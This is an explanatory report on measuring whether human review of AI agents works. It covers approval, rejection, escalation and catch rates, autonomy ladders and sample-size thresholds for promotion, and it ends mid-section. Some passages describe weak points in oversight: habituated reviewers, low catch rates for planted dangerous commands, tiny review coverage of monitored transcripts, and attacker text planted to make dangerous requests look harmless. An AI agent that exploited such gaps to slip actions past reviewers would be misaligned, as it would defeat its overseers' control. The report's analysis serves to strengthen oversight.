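# Measuring whether human review of AI agents is useful: escalation, approval, rejection and modification rates

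## How people review agent work and how the rates are counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it take actions such as querying a database, editing a file, running a command, sending an email or paying an invoice. In an agentic workflow, the agent works through a task as a series of these actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Some actions do harm when they are wrong, so operators often make the agent stop at certain points, called checkpoints, until a person, the reviewer, decides whether it may continue.

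Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 had users approve or reject individual operations while the agent was running. They report that a single request to rework a program's authentication code can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Operators can record each answer and calculate how often the agent asks, how often people approve and how long they take. These figures then serve as evidence about the agent, the reviewer and whether the review is worthwhile, but what they show depends heavily on how they were counted.

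### Two ways a case reaches a person

The simpler way is for the operator to set a rule in advance that every action of a certain kind needs approval, however routine the individual case looks. These rules apply to action classes, which are groups of actions with similar consequences that are about equally easy to reverse. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose twelve classes for financial firms, ranging from reading a record, through drafting a memo and writing to a customer, to releasing a wire transfer and creating further agents. A firm can easily discard a bad draft but can't recall a wire transfer after releasing it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a baseline in which reads run without approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments,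 deletions and messages to outsiders need something stricter. AWS recommends using fixed logic to sort the actions, because a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could be fooled by text an attacker has planted there to make a dangerous request look harmless.

The other way is escalation, in which the agent hands over a case that it cannot settle. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches securities trading, closes low-scoring alerts on its own and passes any alert with an unknown pattern to a person. They contrast it with a loan agent that checks credit and income and pauses before each write to the bank's systems. The difference matters a lot for measurement, because a rule sends the case to a reviewer whether or not the agent has detected a difficulty, while escalation depends on the agent detecting it. Under escalation, a hard case that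 the agent treats as routine never appears among the approvals.

Many workflows mix the two. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a travel agent that may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the new fare adds no more than $200. Within those limits, it may also place a hold on a fare. It asks when the increase comes close to the cap, and it must escalate international trips. Such a handover counts as a rule if a line of code compares the fare with the cap, and as an escalation if the agent relies on its own reading of the request.

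Vendors use "escalation" more loosely. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* counts three things as escalation: a transfer above $25,000 that triggers a business rule, three failed attempts at the same task in one conversation, and a customer's request for a human. A log can separate the measures only if it labels the $25,000 transfer as review by rule and uses "escalation" only for cases the agent hands over.

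### What the reviewer decides on

LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, lists four decisions a reviewer can make. The reviewer can approve an action as it stands, edit it before it runs, reject it with feedback, or respond, which means answering a question from the agent. LangChain warns developers not to use "respond" to refuse an action, because the agent treats the reply as a successful result. An answered question is neither an approval nor a rejection, so counting it as either makes that rate inaccurate.

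If nobody answers a review request, it can end up refused, still open or approved, depending on the product. AWS recommends sending a request that times out to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. LangChain leaves the request pending. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, the instructions for its coding agent Jules, a timer eventually approves the agent's plan if the user navigates away.

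The amount of work under review varies just as much. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes when the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it investigates first and then presents a plan, which the user can approve, rewrite in a text editor or send back for more work. Approving the plan can also let the agent make the edits that follow without asking again. One click may therefore approve a single command or an afternoon's work, and a simple log records either as one approval.

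In some arrangements, a person doesn't review each action. AWS describes standing approvals, where a reviewer accepts a pattern once and later actions that match it run without another approval. AWS advises against approvals so broad that they remove oversight from an entire class of operations. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions have started since August 2026 in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier's verdicts need to be counted separately from human decisions, because they don't show what a person would have decided.

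### The measures on one log

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that updates customer records and issues refunds. In one month, the agent attempts 2,000 actions. A rule sends 300 of them to a reviewer, the agent escalates 200 more, and the other 1,500 run without review. The reviewer approves 430 of these 500 actions unchanged, approves 45 after changing them, and rejects 20. The other five expire without an answer.

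| Measure | Formula | In this log |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | actions reviewed ÷ all actions | 500 ÷ 2,000 = 25% |
| Escalation rate | cases the agent hands to a person ÷ all cases it handles | 200 ÷ 2,000 = 10% |
| Approval rate | proposals approved, with or without changes ÷ proposals reviewed | 475 ÷ 500 = 95% |
| Unmodified approval rate | proposals approved without any human change ÷ proposals reviewed | 430 ÷ 500 = 86% |
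| Modification rate | proposals changed by a person before approval ÷ proposals reviewed | 45 ÷ 500 = 9% |
| Rejection rate | proposals refused ÷ proposals reviewed | 20 ÷ 500 = 4% |
| Expiry rate | proposals that lapse without a decision ÷ proposals reviewed | 5 ÷ 500 = 1% |

The formulas for approval, unmodified approval and modification come from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on running such systems. Each action here counts as one case. "Reviewed" covers every proposal sent to a reviewer, including the five that nobody answered, so the last four rates in the table should add up to 100%. If they don't, records are missing from the log.

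The gap between 95% and 86% is why it is useful to keep two approval rates. Jarmak imagines a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target environment. The approval rate would be 100%, but without the reviewer, the agent would make the same mistake every time.

Approval latency is the time from the request for a decision to the decision, made up of waiting time and active review time. AWS asks operators to log when the notification went out and when the response came back, along with the reviewer's identity, the operation and the decision. Those records are enough to calculate the total latency but not to separate waiting time from review time. Expired requests have no decision time, so an average that leaves them out makes the queue look faster than it was. Armesto and Kolb define a broader measure, time to authorized action, which starts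 with the task and so includes the agent's searching and any clarifying questions.

Two further measures show whether the agent escalated the right cases, and both require someone to judge which cases needed a person. In the shop, no rule covered 1,700 of the actions. Suppose 100 of those needed a person, and the agent escalated 80 of them along with 120 routine ones. The missed escalation rate is the share of cases needing a person that the agent did not escalate, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false escalation rate is the number of routine cases escalated, either as a share of all escalations (120 out of 200, or 60%) or as a share of all routine cases (120 out of 1,600, or 7.5%). *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a workflow where the second reviewer is a model rather than a person, uses the share of routine cases. Statisticians would call the share of escalations that were warranted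 (40%) precision, and the share of cases needing a person that reached one (80%) recall. The approval log alone is not enough to calculate any of these figures. Jarmak advises having people check a sample of flagged cases for false alarms and a sample of unflagged ones for misses.

### How the counting changes the answer

The shop's rates depend on the denominator, even when the agent's behavior stays the same. Its reviewer rejected 4% of proposals, but only 1% of all actions. The escalation rate is 10% over all actions and 11.8% over the 1,700 where the agent had a choice. If the shop used Microsoft's wider definition of escalation and added the 300 cases sent by rule, the rate would be 25% of all actions. Microsoft's *Agent business value metrics reference* also divides by "engaged" sessions rather than by all sessions or actions. If the 2,000 actions came from 400 customer sessions, and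 the 200 escalations occurred in 120 of them, the rate per session would be 30%. If only 300 sessions counted as engaged, including all 120 with an escalation, it would be 40%.

Coverage, the share of agent work that people review, also depends on what the reviews are counted against, and can vary even more. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gathers figures that AI developers have published voluntarily. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or 0.05%. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, those 50 are about 0.0001% of all transcripts, a rate 500 times smaller. The paper estimates that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs at OpenAI were sent for review. Reading transcripts also differs from deciding at a checkpoint, where the agent's action waits for the reviewer's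 decision.

Outcome categories also differ between settings. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines how people review code written by agents. Habituation means paying less attention to requests that are repeated and nearly always harmless. In the last of the paper's ten bands of reviewer experience, 42.4% of reviews are approvals and 5.6% are requests for changes. The other 52% have neither outcome, so the approval rate does not show that these reviewers are stricter than the shop's, who approve 95%. A request for changes also differs from a modification in the shop's data, because the reviewer sends the work back instead of altering it.

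Pooling different kinds of review is a bigger problem, because it hides differences within a single log. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and approve the other 97%, but reject 39% of plans. At those rates, 1,000 prompts and 100 plans would produce 69 rejections in 1,100 decisions, and the pooled rate of 6.3% would describe neither kind of review. Some of the rejected plans might also count as modifications in another product, because users who reject a plan are telling Claude Code to keep planning and can say what to change. The permission prompts are a selected group too. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule allowing shell commands, and the 97% excludes any prompts those rules removed.

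The shop's 500 reviews might divide like this:

| | Record updates | Refunds | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Approved unchanged | 380 (95%) | 50 (50%) | 430 (86%) |
| Approved after changes | 12 (3%) | 33 (33%) | 45 (9%) |
| Rejected | 4 (1%) | 16 (16%) | 20 (4%) |
| Expired | 4 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 5 (1%) |

A manager who assumes the 86% rate applies to all of the agent's work will be too cautious about record updates and far too relaxed about refunds, half of which the reviewer did not accept as proposed. The pooled rate also changes with the mix of work. If next month brings 460 updates and 40 refunds, with the same rates in each class, unmodified approval rises to 91.4% although neither the agent nor the reviewer has changed. Jarmak points out that a steady total can also hide two classes moving in opposite directions, and insists that every denominator cover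 a single action class at a single level of autonomy.

Splitting proposals into classes makes each sample smaller. Jarmak compares nine unmodified approvals out of ten with ninety out of a hundred. Both give 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 60% to 98% for the ten proposals and from about 83% to 94% for the hundred. A shop that separates refunds by size and by country will soon have classes with too few entries to support any decision.

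Many systems record only executed actions, because execution creates the record. If the shop did this, its 20 rejections and 5 expiries would be missing from the log, and approval would be 100% and unmodified approval 90.5%. Jarmak calls this survivorship bias. Leaving out only the expiries gives an approval rate of 96%. A timer that approves the five unanswered requests, as Jules does with plans, also gives 96%, but no person gave those five approvals. Suppose another 40 proposals were missing because customers closed the chat before the reviewer replied. Counting them would make unmodified approval 430 out of 540, or just under 80%. Microsoft has a separate category for abandonment, which covers engaged sessions that time out after 30 minutes without a resolution or an escalation.

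### What the log does not contain

An organization that avoids all of these mistakes has an accurate record of what its reviewer did. Judging whether the reviewer was right also requires facts about the proposals themselves. The error rate is the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong or harmful before any review. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false block rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects or makes worse.

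Leave aside the five expired requests, and suppose that 65 of the remaining 495 proposals were wrong, an error rate of 13.1%. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each change the reviewer made either repaired a wrong proposal or spoiled a sound one. Here are two reviewers, Ada and Ben, who could each have produced the shop's log:

| | Reviewer stops or corrects it | Reviewer lets it through |
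|---|---|---|
| **Wrong proposal** | Caught: Ada 60, Ben 13 | Missed: Ada 5, Ben 52 |
| **Sound proposal** | Falsely blocked: Ada 5, Ben 52 | Correctly passed: Ada 425, Ben 378 |

Ada's catch rate is 60 out of 65, or 92%, and her false block rate is 5 out of 430, or about 1%. Ben catches 20% of the errors and refuses or spoils 12% of the sound proposals. Each intervened 65 times and approved 430 proposals unchanged, so they look the same in the shop's log. Without review, 65 wrong actions would have gone through. Ben prevented 13 of them but refused or spoiled 52 sound proposals.

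More entries will not help. Write *e* for the error rate, *c* for the catch rate, *b* for the false block rate and *i* for the share of decisions in which the reviewer intervened. Then

*i* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *b*

*Jev-LiteMAS* uses the same kinds of quantity for escalations: the share of outputs that need correction, the chance of escalation when there is an error, and the chance when there is none. The log gives *i*, here 13.1%, but none of the three terms on the right. A log ten times as long would give a more precise *i* but would not narrow down the other terms. Even if every intervention was warranted, so that *b* is zero, the operator learns how many errors the reviewer caught but not how many the reviewer missed.

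The table also leaves out the 1,500 actions that nobody reviewed. If 3% of those were wrong, 45 more errors took effect, and the share of all errors that Ada caught falls from 92% to 55% (60 out of 110).

A catch rate can't be calculated from approval logs alone, because they record a missed error as an ordinary approval. One way to measure it is to plant an error. Anthropic did this in a study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers caught it 143 times, or 13.6%. The exact figure may not carry over to ordinary use, because the testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support moving its users off manual approval.

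Hsu and colleagues face the same limit when they try to classify deployments. They would accept that people truly approve each material action only if the log shows reviewers taking time over decisions, sometimes editing and sometimes rejecting. If reviewers consistently seem to accept by reflex, they would classify the deployment as an agent that only asks for help when it needs it. Ben meets the conditions on editing and rejecting, with rates of 9% and 4%. Perhaps for this reason, Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting incorrect proposals, which the system intercepts before they take effect.

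Views differ on what an operator must add to the log to show that review is useful. On one view, the operator needs little more than further entries, counted class by class, until a clean record justifies letting the agent act alone. On a second, the log must include known errors of the kind that would expose Ben. On a third, the operator must record what happened after each decision and estimate what would have happened without a reviewer. On a fourth, no error count can settle the question, because review also provides a person who has the authority to refuse and who answers for the decision.

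## The view that a record of approvals can earn autonomy

On the first view, an operator can take the approval log almost at face value. If reviewers have approved nearly everything an agent proposed in one action class, and changed almost none of it, then the same actions would have gone ahead sooner without review. Suppose the reviewer in the online shop spends two minutes on each record update. The month's 400 updates take about 13 hours to review, and the reviewer changes 12 and refuses 4. That is roughly 50 minutes of reviewing for each intervention, in an action class where a clerk can usually correct a mistake afterwards. The time per intervention rises as the agent improves. If the reviewer stepped in on only 1% of updates, each intervention would take more than three hours of reviewing.

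Some practitioners use a 90% acceptance rate as the point at which human review stops being useful. *The Autonomy Dial* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that the human step adds friction and no value once the unmodified acceptance rate exceeds 90% over a large enough sample. Inteq Group, a consultancy, applies the same 90% threshold to any type of decision that has stayed at the recommendation stage for two quarters. It attributes the delay in granting autonomy to office politics, because managers don't want their names on the memo that gives an agent authority and reports don't record the gains an organization misses by waiting.

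There is also a safety argument for asking users to approve fewer actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) starts from an observation by the developers of OpenClaw, an agent platform, that once prompts arrive faster than users can read them, users switch to an unattended mode and read none. An operator who follows a known rule to stop asking about harmless actions has a better chance of getting a considered answer about dangerous ones. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which sells a gate of this kind, but anyone can check their mathematics without relying on the product.

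### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* reports that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of an agent that handles customer service tasks in banking. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, make up 20 to 25%. If the cost of oversight is proportional to the number of reviews, halving the reviews would cut variable costs by at least 35%, whereas halving the price of tokens would cut them by at most 12.5%. The shares come from McKinsey's own work with clients rather than a published sample, and they exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

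Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, repeats the figure in the Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He argues that banks that require human approval too broadly can lose the efficiency they wanted from automation. He would keep human judgment for suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new counterparties, but might drop it where an agent assembles documents within tight permissions.

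McKinsey's other figures make review look more affordable. When a bank uses agents to take on new customers, the firm expects experts to review only 10 to 20% of runs. In its example of opening an account, two to four teams of people still oversee the agents, yet the cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. The bank therefore saves about 80% before removing any reviewers. McKinsey also recommends redesigning workflows so that fewer cases become exceptions and each review takes less work, which lowers the cost of review without giving the agent any new authority.

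Counting interruptions is another way to measure the burden. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed recorded agent runs through a gate that asks for approval unless it can class an action as a read or as fully restorable. Across 1,209 runs that involved no attack, the gate would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.57 times per run. Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 add-ons and counted an average of 3.2 interruptions per installation. Ordinary shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) caused 85% of them. Letting that one class of action run without approval would have cut interruptions to about 0.5 per installation.

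### A ladder for each action class

An autonomy ladder is a series of levels that give people progressively less say in an action before it happens. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At a checkpoint the user is an approver, and removing the checkpoint makes the user an observer. AWS's ladder has three tiers: approve, notify and autonomous.

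Each class of action earns autonomy separately, based on its own counts of approvals, modifications and outcomes, and moves up one level when it meets a criterion called the promotion threshold. Jarmak compares restarting a service with rotating a credential, which means replacing a password or key that other systems rely on. A second restart can often undo a bad one, but a bad rotation may lock operators out of the tools they need for recovery, so hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that the agent can rotate credentials.

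A common threshold is about 95% unmodified approvals. Jarmak takes this figure from an article by a practitioner, Priya C (2026), and notes that the article reports no measurement to support it. *Governed autonomy*, a guide from the workforce software vendor Gloat, uses the same figure. If managers approve at least 95% of one type of prepared action without modification, Gloat takes that as a signal that the agent could act first and notify the manager afterwards. In its example, the agent enrolls an employee in a course and the manager has 48 hours to reverse the enrollment.

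The rule would promote the shop's record updates, which have an unmodified approval rate of exactly 95%, and hold back its refunds, at 50%. But the 95% confidence interval for 380 unmodified approvals out of 400 runs from about 92% to 97%, so the true rate for record updates could easily be below the threshold. The shop would also lose the 16 changes and refusals that its reviewer made that month. Whether that loss matters depends on what the 16 proposals would have done, which the approval rate doesn't measure.

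Several designs add conditions to the percentage. A second post on tianpan.co (2026) suggests letting an agent issue refunds below $50 alone at first, then raising the limit to $100 and later $200 as it builds a track record at each tier. The post describes 20 successful operations as noise and recommends at least a few hundred at each tier, with a record of who approved the promotion and on what figures. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains more autonomy in a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorization, but the system reduces that autonomy automatically when quality falls.

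*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows agents to be demoted faster than they are promoted, and suggests a cooling-off period to stop an agent moving repeatedly between levels of autonomy. Its promotion rule covers any change that lets through at least one consequential request the old limits would have stopped. Raising a refund cap from $50 to $100 would therefore need evidence, just as removing a checkpoint would.

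The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) compares expanding an agent's autonomy to taking on a new employee, whose scope of action changes with performance and trust. It calls the comparison only structural, because agents have no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to protect. An operator can also replace an agent's model overnight, while an employee remains the same person. Jarmak points out that a record applies to the model, prompts and surrounding software that produced it, so changing any of them reopens the question of whether to promote the agent.

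That is a serious difficulty, since McKinsey reports that agents in production often need adjusting every couple of days. At 400 record updates a month, the shop's reviewer sees about 27 in two days, so if every adjustment voided the approval record, the class would never build up much of a record. The shop has to decide which adjustments are minor enough for old evidence to still count. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* would require the shop to justify that decision each time, because it doesn't presume that past observations still apply.

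### How many clean approvals are enough

A percentage threshold needs a sample size. Jarmak recommends first choosing the smallest rise in failures that would make promotion a mistake, then calculating how many observations are needed to detect it. Taneja and Weber calculate that number for the simplest kind of record, an unbroken run of clean approvals.

Let ε stand for the agent's true failure rate in one action class. Assume for now that the proposals are independent of each other and that the reviewer spots every failure. One proposal is sound with probability 1 − ε, so *N* proposals in a row are all sound with probability (1 − ε)^*N*. The operator chooses a tolerable value for ε and a small probability δ, usually 5%. The run should be long enough that an agent failing at the tolerated rate would produce it with probability δ:

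(1 − ε)^*N* = δ

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and dividing gives

*N* = ln δ ÷ ln(1 − ε)

rounded up to a whole number. For a tolerance of 5%, ln 0.05 is about −2.996 and ln 0.95 is about −0.0513. Dividing gives 58.4, so the agent needs 59 clean approvals. A quick approximation, known as the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the tolerance, which here gives 60.

The same equation gives the highest failure rate that a given record can't rule out. Taneja and Weber apply it to a common rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence, solving for ε gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%, so the agent could still fail about one time in four. This is an upper limit on the failure rate, not a prediction for the next action. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of failure on the eleventh proposal at 1 in 12, or 8.3%.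 Twenty clean approvals lower the limit to 13.9%, and 300 lower it to about 1%, which fits tianpan.co's advice to wait for a few hundred.

Taneja and Weber then assign tolerances to the actions of a coding agent:

| Tolerated failure rate | Action classes | Clean approvals needed in a row | Average number of reviews if a rejection resets the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Documentation, tests, reads, issue administration | 29 | 202 |
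| 5% | Ordinary shell commands, boilerplate code, screen interaction | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | Business logic, dependencies, merges, typed input | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | None assigned (shown for comparison) | 598 | 3,807 |

Even the loosest tolerance needs 29 clean approvals, more than the 27 record updates that reach the shop's reviewer in two days. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that Pheo's own product still ships with a single default threshold of ten for every class that can earn promotion, which is well below the numbers in the table.

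The last column is much larger because one rejection sends the count back to zero. The average number of reviews before the agent completes a run of *N* is

(1 − *p*^*N*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) × *p*^*N*), where *p* = 1 − ε

The figures in the table are for a borderline agent, one whose true failure rate equals the tolerance. A better agent needs fewer reviews. One that fails 1% of the time needs about 81 reviews on average to complete a run of 59, compared with 392 for the borderline agent. In the add-on trial, an installation produced about 2.7 requests to run ordinary shell commands, so a borderline agent would need about 143 installations before the gate stopped requiring approval for those commands.

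Resetting the count after each rejection is less strict than it looks, because the agent gets unlimited attempts. The 95% confidence applies only to a single run whose length the operator fixed in advance. If the operator keeps reviewing until there is a clean run, any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually pass, even one whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance. Under the ten-approval rule, an agent that fails a quarter of the time earns promotion after about 67 reviews on average. By then the reviewer has rejected about 17 of its proposals, but a counter that tracks only the current run omits those rejections. The operator needs the whole history, including every failed attempt at promotion.

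### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that each approval is an independent test, but an agent's actions on one resource tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the shop's 60 latest updates came in six batches, each applying one correction to ten customer records. If a mistake in the correction would spoil the whole batch, the 60 approvals amount to only six independent tests. Six tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to 39%, compared with about 5% for 60 independent tests. Taneja and Weber therefore treat the figures in their table as minimums.

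Even a low failure rate produces failures if an agent runs long enough. At 0.5%, an agent would fail 5 times on average in 1,000 unattended actions, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. Taneja and Weber advise operators with a quarterly failure budget to calculate from it how much evidence they need. For a 95% chance of no failures in 1,000 actions, the true failure rate would have to be about 0.005%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 58,400 clean approvals, nearly 100 times the number in the strictest row of the table.

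Running many tests side by side also raises the chance that at least one record passes by luck. Pheo's tool keeps a separate record, called a lane, for each combination of resource and action class. Since 20 classes can earn promotion, an organization with five code repositories could have 100 lanes. If every lane had a failure rate equal to its tolerance and was tested once, about five would pass by luck, and there would be a 99.4% chance of at least one such pass. Fewer would pass wrongly if most lanes had much lower failure rates. The operator can keep the overall risk at 5% by dividing it among the lanes, so that each uses a δ of 0.05%. At a 5% tolerance, that raises the requirement for each lane from 59 clean approvals to 149.

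### Taking the reviewer away

The calculation also assumes a reviewer who spots every failure. Taneja and Weber consider selection a more serious problem than correlation. The record contains actions that a reviewer let through, so the operator has measured how often the agent and the reviewer fail together. Promotion removes the reviewer, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out from the record alone how often the agent would then fail.

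The size of the gap depends on what the operator counts as a failure. Suppose the shop counts only approved actions that later turned out to be wrong. Ada, the careful reviewer, let through 5 errors among the 430 proposals she approved unchanged, a failure rate of 1.2%. Without her, the rate would have been the agent's own 13.1%, about eleven times as high. Catching more errors would lower the recorded rate further and make the case for removing her appear stronger.

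The shop can avoid this mistake by counting every rejection and modification as a failure. Under that rule, 59 clean approvals in a row from Ada would be good evidence about the agent, because she would probably have caught a wrong proposal and ended the run. The same run from Ben, who catches only 20% of errors, would be much weaker evidence. Taneja and Weber therefore go slightly too far when they say that a clean run under a good reviewer is evidence about the reviewer and not the agent.

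With *c* again standing for the catch rate, each proposal has a probability of ε × *c* of being wrong and getting caught, which ends the run. The 59 approvals therefore put a limit of 5% on ε × *c*, and the limit on the agent's own failure rate is

ε ≤ 5% ÷ *c*

For Ada, with a catch rate of 92%, the limit is 5.4%, and for Ben it is 25%. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test of permission prompts, it would be about 37%. If the reviewer approves everything without looking, *c* is zero and the record puts no limit on the failure rate. An operator who doesn't know the catch rate can't tell which of these cases applies.

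The cases under review may also differ from the ones the agent will handle alone. Staff at the shop might keep awkward refunds for themselves while the agent is under review, then hand them over once it works alone. The record would then cover easier cases than the agent ends up handling.

Operators can get some of the missing evidence before promoting an agent. Gloat starts agents in shadow mode for four to eight weeks. Users don't see the agent's recommendations, and the team compares them with what people decided. Agreement in shadow mode can't come from someone clicking "approve" by habit, but the comparison still treats the human decision as the standard. Operators can also plant errors among the proposals to measure what share reviewers catch, or remove review from a random share of cases and compare the results.

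Later outcomes also help. Jarmak would link each delayed failure to the original approval, and regards a rising unmodified approval rate as an argument against promotion if operators are also rolling back more actions. Gloat would lower the autonomy level of any action type with a high reversal rate. But people only reverse mistakes they notice. If a manager ignores notifications, they will reverse nothing during the 48-hour window, and the record will look the same as a perfect agent's.

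### Pooling, updating and permanent checkpoints

An agent can earn autonomy with fewer approvals if evidence is pooled across the resources within an action class. Suppose an agent has made 12 clean updates in each of five regional databases. Each region's record alone is consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, but the 60 updates together lower that limit to about 5%. The calculation works only if the agent is about equally reliable in all five regions. If one region uses an unusual address format, problems there can be hidden in the pooled record. Taneja and Weber accept that pooling would reduce the number of approvals needed, but for now they prefer to keep the records separate so that trust earned on one resource doesn't carry over to another.

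Another way is to replace the reset with Bayesian updating, in which the operator starts with a range of beliefs about the failure rate and revises them after each review. In the standard version, the Beta-Binomial model, an operator might begin by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* clean approvals and *f* failures, the revised beliefs follow a Beta distribution with parameters *f* + 1 and *s* + 1. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 5%, the operator needs 58 reviews with no failures, 92 with one or 123 with two. A single rejection therefore adds 34 reviews, whereas under the reset rule it erases all earlier progress.

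Bayesian updating uses the whole record and gives a mostly reliable agent a realistic chance of promotion. It also requires a choice of starting beliefs, and a team eager to promote its agent could choose ones that favor it. Taneja and Weber keep the reset partly because an auditor can check it by counting. Neither pooling nor Bayesian updating corrects for missed errors, since both would count Ben's 52 as successes.

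Supporters concede that no record is long enough to earn autonomy for the most dangerous actions. Taneja and Weber bar 13 of their 33 action classes from promotion, including reading credentials, running code fetched from the internet, deploying software and deleting repositories. They argue that a clean record can't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. Jarmak likewise always requires human authorization for irreversible actions and for those that could do widespread damage.

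If an agent rotates credentials three times a month, collecting the 598 clean approvals needed for a 0.5% tolerance would take more than 16 years. Jarmak concludes that a local record can't justify wider autonomy for an action when the deployment will never produce enough cases, even if every case so far has gone well.

Someone still has to decide which actions need a permanent checkpoint. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions by how far an operator can undo them, from R0, which covers reads, to R4, which covers any message delivered to outsiders and any action the classifier doesn't recognize. An action counts as exactly restorable (R1) only if the operator has a full record of the earlier state, the operator can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

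People can disagree about whether an action meets those conditions. Sufi, assisted by an AI model, rated 148 tools and matched the draft classification on only 75. He rated 67 of the other 73 more severely. The two authors don't treat this as a test of accuracy, but it shows that an operator could let an agent earn autonomy over an action that a second person would have kept behind a checkpoint.

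Operators can sometimes move an action to a safer class by changing the system around it. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, saving a copy of a private file before the agent edits it can make the edit restorable, provided the operator confirms the copy first. That could justify dropping the approval requirement for the edit without waiting for a longer record. A saved copy cannot undo a payment or a message that someone has already read, so those actions stay with a reviewer however high their approval rate is.

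## The view that reviewers must be tested on known errors

Keeping a reviewer on payments and outgoing messages helps only if the reviewer notices the bad ones. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, therefore treat the reviewer as a detector. A smoke alarm that stays silent all year may be working in a house with no fires, or it may have a flat battery, and the owner can find out only by testing it. On this view, the way to learn how good reviewers are is to show them errors the operator already knows about.

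*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. A badly designed screen, too little time or a lack of training can make the person miss a cue.

### Why 97% approval fits almost any reviewer

A permission prompt usually offers two answers, so assume for now that the reviewer can approve or reject but not edit, and that every request gets an answer. Let *e*, *c* and *b* again stand for the error rate, catch rate and false block rate. Of *N* proposals, *N* × *e* are wrong, and the reviewer rejects *N* × *e* × *c* of those. The other *N* × (1 − *e*) are sound, and the reviewer rejects *N* × (1 − *e*) × *b* of those. Adding the two kinds of rejection and dividing by *N* gives

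rejection rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *b*

This is the equation for the shop's interventions, with rejection as the only way to intervene. Here are three very different combinations that all give a rejection rate of 3%, and so an approval rate of 97%, for 1,000 proposals:

| | Good agent, perfect reviewer | Good agent, random refusals | Poor agent, weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 3% | 20% |
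| Catch rate | 100% | 3% | 13.6% |
| False block rate | 0% | 3% | 0.35% |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 30 | 1 | 27 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 0 | 29 | 3 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 0 | 29 | 173 |

Checking the rejections might not expose the problem. The weak reviewer is right about 27 of 30 rejections, which looks like good judgment, but also approves 173 errors. A manager would have to check the approvals, about 18% of which are wrong.

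When errors are rare, the approval rate hardly depends on the catch rate. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer refuses 3% of the sound ones. A reviewer who catches every dangerous proposal approves 96.9% of all proposals, and one who catches none approves 97.0%. Rewording the prompts could easily change the approval rate by more than that.

The log does set one limit. Correct rejections can't outnumber all rejections, so the catch rate is at most the rejection rate divided by the error rate. If an audit finds that 20% of proposals are wrong and the reviewer rejects only 3%, the reviewer catches at most 15% of errors. An operator who has measured the catch rate and the false block rate can also work backwards to the agent's error rate:

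*e* = (rejection rate − *b*) ÷ (*c* − *b*)

For the weak reviewer, this gives (3% − 0.35%) ÷ (13.6% − 0.35%), or 20%. The formula cannot be used for the reviewer who refuses at random, because *c* equals *b* and the denominator is zero. That reviewer's rejections contain no information about the agent.

### Sensitivity and response bias

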